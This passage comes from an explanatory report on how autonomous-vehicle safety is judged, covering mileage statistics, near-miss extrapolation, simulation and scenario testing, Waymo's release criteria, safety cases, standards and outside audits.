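The required distance depends much more on the assessor's starting confidence than on how ambitious the target is. If the assessor is still 90% sure but the target drops from 100 times safer to 20 times, the requirement rises only from 69 million miles to 72 million. If the target stays at 100 times but the assessor is only 50% sure, it rises to 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure. So anyone who relies on the shorter distance has to justify the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple safety systems, separate from the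 machine learning, that engineers can verify by conventional means.

The advantage also disappears after a death. To support a rate of about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, the method requires 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely. A death is much more likely if the cars belong to the bad 10%, so it takes a great many miles without another death to outweigh that evidence.

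Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. The new version needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that it is no worse, about 19 million if the assessor is 99% certain, and about 170 million at 80%. The last figure is more than the old version needed, because the assessor had direct grounds for confidence in the old version and has only a comparison for the new one. A company that wants to apply its existing record to a new release therefore needs strong evidence that the update did not make the car less safe.

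A log might record that a car's safety monitor made a mistake but not whether the monitor braked for nothing or missed a real hazard. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that assumptions meant to be conservative about such gaps can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions. The paper also describes a method for expanding deployment in stages, using the record so far to determine how much further driving an assessor can expect to be free of failures.

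RAND's simple arithmetic is still useful. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher who worked on the Bayesian reply defends it as a check on exaggerated claims. A record that is too short even on the assumption that nothing has changed is certainly too short once changes are taken into account.

### Do lesser crashes predict deaths?

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a fleet can measure its injury rate in about one-seventieth of the miles. Waymo has already driven more than the 161 million miles that RAND's table lists for injuries. If injury rates reliably predicted death rates, a fleet would not need to drive billions of miles to prove its safety.

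Among human drivers, places with higher rates of injury crashes tend to have higher rates of serious ones too. In Waymo's benchmarks, crashes with a serious or fatal injury make up between 5% and 6% of all injury crashes in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin, and about 3% in Atlanta. In any of the first four cities, the serious-injury rate could be estimated fairly well from the injury rate alone.

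The ratio of serious crashes to lesser ones changes when software drives. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. If serious crashes had fallen by the same proportion, its cars would have been in about ten, but they were in about three. The drop in injury crashes was therefore a poor predictor of the drop in serious crashes, which was larger.

One likely reason is that the mix of crashes has changed. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that when a crash type falls by more than the total, it makes up a smaller share of the remaining crashes. Waymo's injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but its rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. Rear-end crashes make up about half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes, compared with about a sixth for human drivers, and they are usually less deadly than side impacts at intersections.

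The error could also go the other way. A software fault that caused no minor crashes but killed one person every 50 million miles would cause five or six deaths over 271 million miles, nearly twice the national human rate. Yet the reduction in injury crashes would only fall from 82.1% to about 81.6%, and the fleet would still have about 86% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Injury rates can show that a fleet prevents a great deal of harm, but regulators still need to count deaths separately and investigate each one.

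Takeovers by safety drivers during testing are even more common. Zhao and colleagues think the downward trend in takeovers is useful for planning, but they reject extrapolating from it to make a claim about safety.

### Estimating crashes from near misses

Near misses are even more common than minor crashes, and a car's sensors can measure them. A common measure is time to collision, the number of seconds before two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. Near misses can be counted by how often it drops below some threshold, but *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out that this count doesn't estimate how likely a crash is.

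Analysts can estimate the number of crashes from near misses using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the size of a once-a-century flood from shorter records. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) describes the steps. Analysts fit a curve to the most extreme near misses and extend it to a time to collision of zero, which is a crash. They then multiply the share of the curve beyond that point by the number of near misses to get the expected number of crashes.

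The result depends heavily on the shape of the curve where there are no data. Suppose the threshold is one second and near misses typically go about 0.2 seconds below it. The usual formula for the chance that a near miss becomes a crash is (1 + ξ/0.2)^(−1/ξ), where ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. About 1 near miss in 1,000 ends in a crash if ξ is −0.1, compared with about 17 in 1,000 if ξ is +0.1. With few extreme cases, analysts may struggle to tell those two values apart.

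Researchers have used the method with sensor data from automated vehicles to estimate crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. For a driverless fleet, it works best for crashes that differ only slightly from near misses, such as those caused by following too closely. It works much less well for a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, because that car may have had no close calls before it hits someone. The method predicts collisions, so estimating deaths also requires estimating how severe those collisions would be, which is as uncertain as any other forecast from lesser crashes.

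## Simulation, crash reconstruction and test tracks

Before a car drives without a safety driver, its developer can test the software in thousands of dangerous situations in simulation, and in a smaller number on a closed track with dummies in place of people. These tests endanger almost nobody and can produce results within weeks. They are good at finding situations that the software handles badly. Showing that the software is safe overall is harder, because the tests would need to contain the right situations in the right proportions, with realistic sensors and road users.

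### How a scenario test works

In *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo describes in detail how it tested its software before starting driverless rides in San Francisco and downtown Phoenix. The tests cover situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car has to brake or swerve hard.

Engineers choose the situations to test by listing combinations of road users, starting positions, maneuvers, road features and traffic controls. They drop combinations that cannot occur in the operational design domain (ODD) or cannot lead to a conflict, and check the rest against crash databases and videos of human near crashes. Waymo already had a set for the Phoenix suburb of Chandler, but its test cars recorded eight to nine times as many pedestrians in the new areas, so engineers added cases in which someone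 steps out of a crowd or jumps from the back of a delivery truck.

Each situation then becomes many test cases with different speeds, distances and timings. Nobody can test every combination, since ten values for each of eight parameters would give 100 million cases per situation. Waymo picks representative cases, mostly of middling difficulty, because very easy cases and unavoidable crashes don't separate good drivers from bad ones. Most cases begin as sensor recordings of encounters that drivers stage on a test track. Engineers can move the other car or pedestrian in the recording to make a collision more likely than would be safe on the track. They build the most dangerous cases, such as high-speed ones, entirely in software.

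To pass, the software must have no more collisions and no more serious-injury crashes than the NIEON driver, the modeled human who is unimpaired and watching the conflict. It must meet this standard in each of 35 groups of situations, so good results with cars cannot offset poor results with pedestrians. The test does not estimate whether a hard stop would cause an uninvolved driver to hit the car from behind. This omission matters because many of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions.

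The software passed the final set, which had more than 13,000 cases, 48% of them involving pedestrians or cyclists. To see what the set had missed, Waymo reviewed 419 events from road testing in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the car would otherwise have been in a collision. The set had no equivalent for 106 of them, or 25%. Many of these involved vehicles leaving parking spots or driveways in unexpected ways.

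Waymo added the missing cases, but the set may still be incomplete. A better check would be to collect new events and see whether the missing share had fallen. The 25% applies only to the difficult moments reviewed, not to all driving. The cases are also not weighted by how often each situation occurs on the road, so a pass rate cannot be converted into a crash rate.

### How the NIEON model reacts

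Older models often gave every driver a fixed reaction time, such as 1.5 seconds for a surprising event. But in experiments with a braking car ahead, average reaction times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, depending mostly on how closely the driver was following. *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents a model in which reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes clear.

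Suppose the car ahead brakes for no visible reason. The clock starts at the first surprising sign, such as its brake lights. The danger counts as clear once the car's apparent size, measured as an angle in the driver's view, is growing by 0.05 radians per second. The time between these two points is the ramp-up time. Analysts marked both points by hand in 36 rear-end crashes and near crashes from a large study of everyday American driving, and fitted a straight line:

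response time = 0.63 seconds + 0.47 × ramp-up time

The modeled driver responds after 1.10 seconds if the danger takes one second to become clear, and after 2.04 seconds if it takes three. The driver then brakes or swerves about as hard as people do in real near crashes. At 30 mph, with the shorter response time, the car would stop in about 27 meters, covering more than half of that distance before the brakes come on.

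Waymo fits separate lines for other kinds of conflict. The benchmark is demanding in that the simulator tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps the best result, whereas a person has to choose without knowing the outcome. But it is lenient in that the modeled driver takes over at the speed and position that Waymo's software had already chosen, which leaves the comparison open to Koopman's objection that it ignores prudent slowing. Waymo also sets the response time, and a slower setting would make the test easier to pass. Its setting is stricter for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for those with vehicles.

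A newer model addresses some of these limits. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025), in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, simulate a driver who keeps predicting what others will do, builds up surprise when the predictions fail, and makes a new plan once the surprise passes a threshold. The model produces the choice of maneuver as well as its timing. They adjusted it by hand to match human behavior in two kinds of conflict, then tried it with the same settings on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at an intersection. This tests the model better than fitting it to all three conflicts would, but it is still a small test.

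Waymo now uses a version called Reference Driver, or ReD (Waymo, 2026). Waymo says ReD can also model a driver who anticipates a conflict and avoids it, and that it runs without human annotation. In the 2025 research version, the team still wrote in the relevant traffic norms separately for each scenario. Waymo has released the research code for non-commercial use, so outsiders can at least examine the method.

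### Replaying fatal crashes

Another way to find test cases is to use crashes that have already killed someone. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started from every fatal crash in Chandler between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes from police reports, photographs and other records, without knowing what the work was for. After excluding unsuitable vehicles and roads outside the ODD, the team had 72 crashes. It replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software, which gave 91 simulations:

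| Driver replaced by Waymo's software | Simulations | Crash avoided | Crash less severe | No improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one whose surprising move began the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| The one who had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three cases with no improvement, another vehicle hit the car from behind. The perfect score in the first row is unsurprising, because software that obeys signals and stays in its lane removes the cause of crashes in which a human driver ran a red light or drifted.

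The larger problem is that a set of fatal human crashes contains only situations that people failed to handle, and leaves out those that people handle easily but software might not. The results can therefore show which human crashes the software would prevent, but not how many new ones it would cause. The team also ran each case only once, without allowing for errors in the reconstructions. Claims Journal's *Alphabet’s Waymo Says Its Tech Would Avoid Fatal Human Crashes* (2021) pointed out that the study was not an independent assessment.

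A follow-up by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, added the NIEON driver. It excluded the three crashes from behind, leaving 36 cases in which the software had to respond to someone else. The software's ordinary driving avoided the conflict in 20 of them. In the other 16, it had to brake or swerve urgently, and it avoided 12 crashes, compared with 10 for the NIEON driver. The estimated risk of serious injury fell by 93% with the software and by 84% with the NIEON driver.

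A difference of two crashes is small. The software did better mainly because it reacted earlier. The NIEON driver, a modeled human, had not begun to react before impact in three of its six crashes. All six involved someone turning left across the car's path.

Engineers can also use simulation to calculate what would have happened in a road test if the safety driver had not taken over. Of 47 contacts that Waymo reported from 6.1 million miles of driving in 2019, 29 happened only in simulation. In one case from *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), a tractor-trailer failed to stop at a stop sign and the simulated car braked from 44 mph to 31 mph. Developers get crash data this way without a real crash, but the result depends on assumptions about what the other driver would have done.

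### Michigan's competency test

Waymo employees wrote all of these studies, though academics in Delft co-wrote the one on the newer driver model. Researchers at the University of Michigan have designed an assessment that an outsider can run without knowing how the software works. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides it into a Behavioral Competency Test, which resembles a driver's license exam, and a Driving Intelligence Test, which estimates a crash rate in simulated traffic.

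A behavioral competency is a driving task that an ADS must be able to perform, such as yielding to a pedestrian. The researchers chose 14, covering the types of crash that accounted for 63.3% of crashes reported in the surrounding county in 2021. For most tasks, they rated each possible case by how hard the car would have to brake, accelerate or change lanes to avoid a collision, compared with what human drivers do. For a vehicle cutting in, they used 11,701 recorded examples. They left out trivial and physically impossible cases and chose more test cases where the task was harder. They run each case three times, and the ADS fails the whole competency if it has a single collision.

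Software that passes every case earns a certificate at a stated confidence level, which was 95% in the trial. That figure depends on the assumption that software which passes one case will also pass similar ones. Liu and colleagues set the chance of a hidden failure near a passed case to zero in their cut-in example. The 95% is therefore closer to a measure of how thoroughly the cases cover the range than to a measured chance that the car is competent. The tests could miss a narrow fault between two cases.

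Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the assessment on Autoware.Universe, open-source software for Level 4 driving. They ran it in a simulation of Mcity, the university's test track. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies:

| Task | Cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to a vehicle cutting in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
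| Follow the vehicle ahead | 40 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a vehicle drifting over from the next lane | 36 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle crossing into the lane | 51 | 71.2% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left | 99 | 55.6% | Fail |
| Make an unprotected left turn | 91 | 2.6% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 2.8% | Fail |
| Make a right turn | 37 | 32.4% | Fail |
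| Respond to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk | 33 | 78.8% | Fail |
| Respond to a pedestrian at a crosswalk | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Merge into a roundabout | 40 | 6.7% | Fail |
| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 45.9% | Fail |
| Pass a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane | 84 | 0% | Pass |
| Respond to a traffic light | 40 | 0% | Pass |

The software crashed in 7 of 273 runs with an unprotected left turn, but in runs with a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, it hit the pedestrian in 78 of 99. It also drove poorly in some of the runs it passed. When another vehicle cut in, it reacted too cautiously in 81% of runs, which could lead to a rear-end crash on a real road.

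### Making dangerous encounters more frequent

The competency test gives no crash rate. In principle, a simulator could measure one by driving the software through ordinary traffic, but serious conflicts are so rare that this would take an enormous amount of computing. The Driving Intelligence Test uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common in the simulation and then corrects for their added frequency. The Michigan work builds on a 2023 *Nature* paper by Feng and colleagues. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes how other researchers had already applied importance sampling to simpler lane-change and car-following tests.

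Suppose that a dangerous cut-in happens once in 10,000 encounters, and that the car crashes in 20% of these cut-ins and never otherwise. Its crash rate is then 2 in 100,000 encounters, so an ordinary simulation of 100,000 encounters would produce only about two crashes, too few for a reliable estimate.

If the simulator instead produces a cut-in in half of all encounters, 1,000 encounters will include about 500 cut-ins and 100 crashes. Each crash receives a weight equal to the probability of a cut-in on the road divided by its probability in the simulator, or 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated crash rate is then 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000, or 2 in 100,000, which is correct. An ordinary simulation would need about 5.5 million encounters to be as precise.

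This method is weak when the software has a fault that nobody expected. Suppose the software also crashes once in every 50,000 ordinary encounters, which doubles its true crash rate to 4 in 100,000. The faster simulation includes only about 500 ordinary encounters, so about 99 times in 100 the fault will not show up and the estimate will be half the true rate. If the fault does show up, that one crash has a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to around 50 times the true rate. The estimates are right on average over many runs, but a regulator may see the result of only one.

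In Michigan's simulator, the software under test drives among many simulated vehicles. At each moment, the simulator takes each possible move by a nearby vehicle, multiplies its probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash, and adds up the results for each vehicle. It then makes the vehicle with the highest total more likely to choose dangerous moves, while the others behave normally. The crash estimates assume that the car under test reacts like a human driver, so the simulator is best at finding dangers that people and software share, and may be slow to find faults that only the software has.

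### What Autoware's crash rate means

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated track and had an estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 per million miles, so the software crashed roughly 1,000 times as often. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because crash records miss some minor collisions while a simulator counts every contact.

The laps also exposed faults that the competency test had not. In one small roundabout, the software sometimes froze when another vehicle entered, but only if the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. Its developers fixed the problem after the researchers reported it. The software also stopped at a green light for a vehicle facing a red one, because its predictions ignored traffic signals.

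The Autoware.Universe result shows that software can stop at red lights, follow traffic and yield at crosswalks and still be far too dangerous to release. It does not show that commercial robotaxis are dangerous. Liu and colleagues chose Autoware.Universe because it is available to researchers, and they say it may not match systems such as Waymo's. At Autoware's crash rate, Waymo's fleet would have had nearly 12,000 crashes a week in the spring of 2026, too many to go unnoticed.

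It also does not show how well the method would work on a safer system. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, so an ordinary simulation would also have found many crashes. Software as safe as a human driver would crash about once every 330,000 miles, so the estimate would depend much more on the importance sampling. A trial on a commercial system would be more informative.

The researchers also tested a Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on the real track. A robotic platform carrying a dummy vehicle turned left across its path, and another carrying a dummy child crossed the road in front of it. The Tesla passed all ten cases, but this is weak evidence, since software that failed a quarter of such cases would still pass ten in a row about 6% of the time. A Lincoln running Autoware also drove on the track among virtual vehicles, and hit one that had run a red light.

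### How far the results can be trusted

Waymo checks its simulator before each driverless launch by repeating about 70 cases on a track with the same software. The simulation must produce at least as many collisions as the track does, so that any simulator error makes the driving software look worse. This requirement is sensible, but the check doesn't cover conflicts with other vehicles, which make up just over half of the test set. It uses soft pedestrian and cyclist dummies because the car has to be able to hit them safely. Kusano and colleagues also leave sensor failures to other tests.

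The researchers in the Michigan trial simplified sensing further by giving Autoware the true position of every road user, so the software never had to detect anyone. Its crash rate therefore reflects only poor decisions, and a car that had to find pedestrians with cameras and lidar would probably crash more often.

Simulated people are also hard to get right. Michigan's simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real figure of 3.00. That match is partly a result of tuning, because the researchers adjusted how often these drivers make mistakes so that the mix of crashes would match real records. It doesn't show that people would behave the same way around a driverless car. Newer simulators are designed to reproduce how crashes unfold as well as how often they happen. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) describes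 one that models a driver's intention, awareness of the risk, emergency response and the collision itself, and matches the timing of real crashes better than competing methods.

A test also has to continue long enough to find the worst failures. In the 2023 Cruise crash, the robotaxi stopped and then dragged the pedestrian. Michigan's competency test ends at the first collision, its simulated laps restart after a collision, and Waymo's reconstructions count only the first impact, so all three could miss a failure that happens after the first impact.

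Developers can also tune software to a test they know. Scanlon and colleagues warn of this danger with the 72 Chandler crashes, and it applies to Waymo's larger set too, because engineers can use it to try out software changes during development. A fixed set does let engineers compare one release with the next. Michigan's simulated traffic changes on every lap, so it is harder to prepare for, but the tests of its 14 competencies would become predictable if every developer knew the exact cases.

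The tester's independence therefore matters as much as the design of the test. Waymo chose its own cases, ran the simulations and set the pass mark. The US transportation department and the National Science Foundation partly funded the Michigan work, according to the first version of the paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). But outside testers still need companies to supply a car or software. If American regulators go ahead with their plan to require competency tests, they could publish the tasks and the pass mark in advance and have an independent examiner draw the exact cases at random on the day of the test.

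## Safety cases and audits

Simulation, track tests and road miles each provide part of the evidence a company needs before it removes the safety driver or releases new software. A safety case combines this evidence in one document. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) describes it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. A case for robotaxis on dry streets in Phoenix therefore doesn't cover the same cars in a Denver snowstorm.

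The safety case is older than driverless cars. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) traces it to industries that had to explain how they would keep a dangerous technology safe, often after a disaster such as the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform.

### A safety case for one claim

A developer's claim that its car stops for a school bus with flashing red lights is too vague to test, because it specifies neither where the claim applies nor how often the car may fail. A better claim is that, within its operational design domain (ODD), the car illegally passes a stopped school bus no more than, for example, once in 10,000 encounters.

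The developer could support this claim with four smaller ones, all of which need to hold:

| Smaller claim | Evidence before launch | How it could be wrong | Measurement in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software's rules match the law in each state | Legal review | The company enters a state with a different rule for divided roads | Tickets and complaints, by state |
| The car recognizes the bus and its lights in time | Recordings of buses in sun, rain and darkness | A truck hides the bus, or low sun washes out the lights | Footage from cameras on buses, compared with the car's log |
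| The car then stops and stays stopped | Simulation and track tests | The car stops, then creeps past after a pause | Cases in which the car moves off while the lights are flashing |
| New software versions still do all this | The same tests, repeated for each release | A change to how the car passes parked trucks also affects buses | Illegal passes per 1,000 encounters, by version |

A safety case can fail even when all its evidence is accurate. For example, tests might show that the car stops reliably behind a school bus, while most illegal passes happen when the bus is on the other side of the road. A reviewer therefore has to check whether the evidence supports the claim.

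Measurements taken while the cars are in service need the same scrutiny. Waymo's cars have driven past stopped school buses. If a car fails to recognize a bus, its log may show no encounter, and a success rate calculated from the log would then leave out the worst failures. Many American school districts use cameras on buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, and these cameras would record such failures.

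A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a claim, with a threshold beyond which the claim is probably false. If the claim is that a fleet makes fewer than 1 illegal pass per 10,000 encounters, two illegal passes in the first 1,000 encounters would be enough to conclude that it is probably false, because a fleet that met the target would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of making at least two. But confirming the claim with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 encounters without an illegal pass, by the zero-event rule.

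Favarò and colleagues call crash counts lagging indicators because they record harm that has already happened. Illegal passes of school buses are a leading indicator, since most hurt nobody but reveal the danger before a child steps into the road. Once the indicator crosses its threshold, the developer can repair the software or narrow the safety claim, for instance by keeping cars off school routes at pickup time, but raising the threshold instead would make the indicator useless.

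### What the standards ask for

ISO 26262, the standard on electronic faults, requires developers to find and control hazards such as a camera that fails as the car approaches a bus. The 2018 edition was still current in June 2026, and ISO has a third edition in draft.

ISO 21448 covers unsafe behavior that occurs without a fault. Developers who follow it look for gaps in what they specified and limits in what the system can do, such as a working camera that can't make out a bus's lights against a low sun. The current edition, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the first, and ISO has approved work on a second.

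UL 4600 requires developers to produce a safety case and lists the topics they must consider in it. UL published the third and latest edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, in 2023. UL describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable case, so a developer could meet all of them and still overlook something important.

ISO/TS 5083 is specific to Level 3 and Level 4 driving. It gives guidance on a system's whole life, including how to set criteria for acceptable risk and how to monitor cars after launch. The first edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), replaced a 2020 technical report, and ISO registered a revision in December 2025.

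None of the four specifies how many school buses a developer's cars may pass, so the developer has to choose that number and defend it.

### How Waymo approves a release

Waymo decides whether to launch using a safety framework made up of principles, test methods and rules on who approves a release. It first published the framework in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). The safety case is a separate set of documents that explains the framework and examines it for weaknesses. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says that the company compares the cars' record with its predictions after launch.

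The company sorts hazards by source. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between sensors. Behavioral hazards come from how the vehicle drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. Operational hazards come from running a fleet in public, such as an intruder getting into a car.

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, set out the twelve criteria that Waymo applies before it releases new software, enters a new area or introduces a new vehicle:

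| Criterion | What Waymo checks |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have found the causes of each hazard and reduced those that exceed a risk target |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could get in, and how much harm could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes a test for each requirement, and how risky any gaps are |
| Collision avoidance testing | Whether it handles conflicts that others start at least about as well as a reference driver |
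| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
| Rules of the road | Whether it obeys traffic law, including success rates per encounter for priority rules |
| Vulnerable road users | How it behaves near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
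| High-severity assessment | How it handles situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug, and whether staff have dealt with it |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve the remaining risks above "very low" on time |
| Field safety | Whether monitoring can catch new dangers and, if necessary, suspend the service |

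How the car behaves around school buses would fall under the criterion for rules of the road. Several other criteria, including system safety and risk management, partly measure how thoroughly staff have done their work, which is useful but doesn't measure how the car drives.

Favarò and colleagues think that nobody can yet combine such different kinds of risk into a single score, so Waymo's managers weigh the results together. No criterion formally outranks the others, although a single event has been enough to block a deployment.

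At Waymo, the specialist responsible for each method proposes targets and reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior managers reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, and a safety board then decides. Waymo sets the targets before each evaluation, so managers can't easily adjust them to suit the results. But the paper doesn't include the targets, so outsiders can't judge how demanding they are.

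The board also decides how to introduce the release. It can exclude driving in dense fog, update part of the fleet first, cap the total mileage or allow more miles in one city than in another. A mileage cap protects the public, but an uneventful first stage is weak evidence that the release has no rare faults.

Other developers also rely on judgment. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing practices at several companies, found no universal rule for deciding when a system has had enough testing. Participants mentioned collision avoidance, scenario coverage, mileage targets and comparisons with human drivers. One stressed how hard it is to know when there is enough road data to call a system mature.

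### The Case Credibility Assessment

A safety case can contain hundreds of test results and still prove little. *Risk Management Core* (2023) therefore distinguishes the primary argument, which connects the evidence to the claim, from a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust that connection. It concludes that a justifiable approval decision needs both. Waymo uses the Case Credibility Assessment, which Favarò and colleagues introduced in 2023, to examine whether its safety case deserves trust.

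Reviewers assess both the safety argument and the evidence for it. For the argument, they ask whether each criterion uses a sensible measure and target, and whether the criteria together are enough to support the conclusion. For the evidence, they ask whether staff produced it rigorously and whether it represents the conditions in which the cars will drive. They also check that teams follow the documented procedures.

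For each criterion, the safety case must then support the claims that the criterion is reasonable and that the test method gives credible evidence that the system meets it. Waymo sets out the argument in a table with columns for the context, the reasoning and links to internal evidence. Two more columns record the argument's limitations and the alternatives Waymo rejected, with its reasons.

To find gaps, Waymo maps each test of driving behavior by five features:

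- how severe the harm could be
- whether the car or another road user starts the conflict
- whether the car has to obey a rule, avoid a conflict or avoid a collision
- whether all its systems are working
- whether the test judges single events or overall rates

Its collision avoidance tests, for example, cover only conflicts that others start while the car is in full working order, and they give weaker evidence about the most severe crashes. Other methods have to cover the rest. Even a perfect score in those tests would do little to support the school bus claim, because a car can pass a bus illegally without hitting anyone.

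Favarò and colleagues write that in a safety case, "well-made arguments do not imply a good ADS" (automated driving system), since the quality of the writing mostly reflects the skill of the writers. They worry more about claims that lack evidence or no longer match how the service runs.

### Safety management and outside audits

A safety case can be out of date as soon as the software changes, so a company also needs a safety management system. This is the company's day-to-day routines for handling safety, including who is responsible for it, how staff report hazards and how managers check that a fix has worked. In the school bus example, the system determines who reads a complaint from a school district, who can take cars off the route that afternoon and who corrects the safety case. Waymo's system includes internal audits, and the company revises its training and procedures based on what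 it learns from them and from running the fleet.

Waymo has also brought in TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company. In December 2024, Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its program for working with emergency responders (Waymo, 2024). In November 2025, it announced that TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case program and its remote assistance (Waymo, 2025).

To assess Waymo's safety case program, the auditors reviewed its policies for writing claims, choosing evidence and managing the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they applied those policies consistently. They found that the program met ISO 15026-2, an international standard on assurance cases, and followed a best-practice guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group. To assess remote assistance, they spent several days on site and compared training and daily practice with another of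 the consortium's guides.

These audits are good evidence that Waymo has an orderly method and that its employees use it. Waymo's announcement doesn't suggest that TÜV SÜD set its own safety target or judged whether the cars met one. In June 2026, seven months after the announcement, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars because some had driven past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). A company can follow its procedures and still miss a hazard, so the recall doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, but it does show why a regulator shouldn't treat an audit of process as a measure of how the cars drive.

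### What other developers have published

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, has published the structure of its safety case as a tree of claims. The tree shows what the company thinks it must prove, such as that the truck drives proficiently and fails safely, but not the internal test results that would prove it. Gatik, another trucking company, has published a framework for assessing its safety case and committed to having the result validated, according to Favarò and colleagues.

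*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes how BMW developed and released its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h (37 mph). Some numbers in the paper's examples are deliberately unrealistic to make the method easier to follow. As with Waymo, outsiders can therefore study BMW's reasoning but can't check its decision to release the system.

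Zoox has published safety reports that focus on its vehicle's design, including its backup systems. Tesla regularly publishes the number of miles between crashes for cars using its driver-assistance software. Those figures provide data on outcomes, which a safety case alone cannot, but they cover only driving supervised by a human.

### Who checks the argument

Developers write their own safety cases, which creates a conflict of interest. The company chooses the claims, sets the targets, collects the evidence and earns money if the case supports deployment. Waymo tries to limit this conflict by separating roles. Safety experts who did not develop or run the test methods write the case, the people who run the methods check the descriptions for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. But all of them are internal to Waymo. An outside assessor offers more protection, especially one who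 can choose which claims to examine and see the raw evidence.

Even honest writers may fall into confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has warned that people who argue that a system is safe tend to collect evidence for that conclusion and neglect evidence against it. Waymo added the columns for limitations and rejected alternatives in response to this kind of criticism. The columns help, but a writer can fill them with objections that are easy to answer. Safety performance indicators depend on what happens on the road, which the writer doesn't control, so they are a stronger check if the company sets the thresholds in advance and counts failures that its own sensors might miss.

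A safety case also can't address hazards nobody has thought of. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that, as the company expands, its cars keep running into situations they have no script for. Waymo's high-severity criterion partly addresses this by tracking how often new dangerous situations turn up. A falling rate suggests that fewer remain to be found, but only in places where the cars already drive, and the rate could rise again in a new city.

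Outsiders can rarely test a safety case, because companies seldom publish it in full. Favarò and colleagues call their 2023 account "a methods paper, not a results paper". Developers have legitimate reasons to keep some material private, such as details that would help an attacker. They have weaker reasons to withhold a claim, its threshold and the measured result. A company could report illegal passes per 10,000 school bus encounters without revealing how its software works.

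Regulators can see confidential material if the law lets them ask for it. In California, Waymo had to seek the utilities commission's approval for an updated passenger safety plan in 2026. Michigan, by contrast, accepts an operator's own statement that its vehicles can operate safely and does not review the operational design domain (ODD), according to *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026). Even a regulator with full access needs staff who can find flaws in a long technical argument.

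## Crash records and insurance claims compared with human drivers

Outsiders can rarely read a company's safety case, but the federal regulator, NHTSA, publishes the company's crash reports. NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) of 2021 requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving. Waymo also publishes its mileage, so researchers can calculate how often its cars crash and compare that rate with human drivers'.

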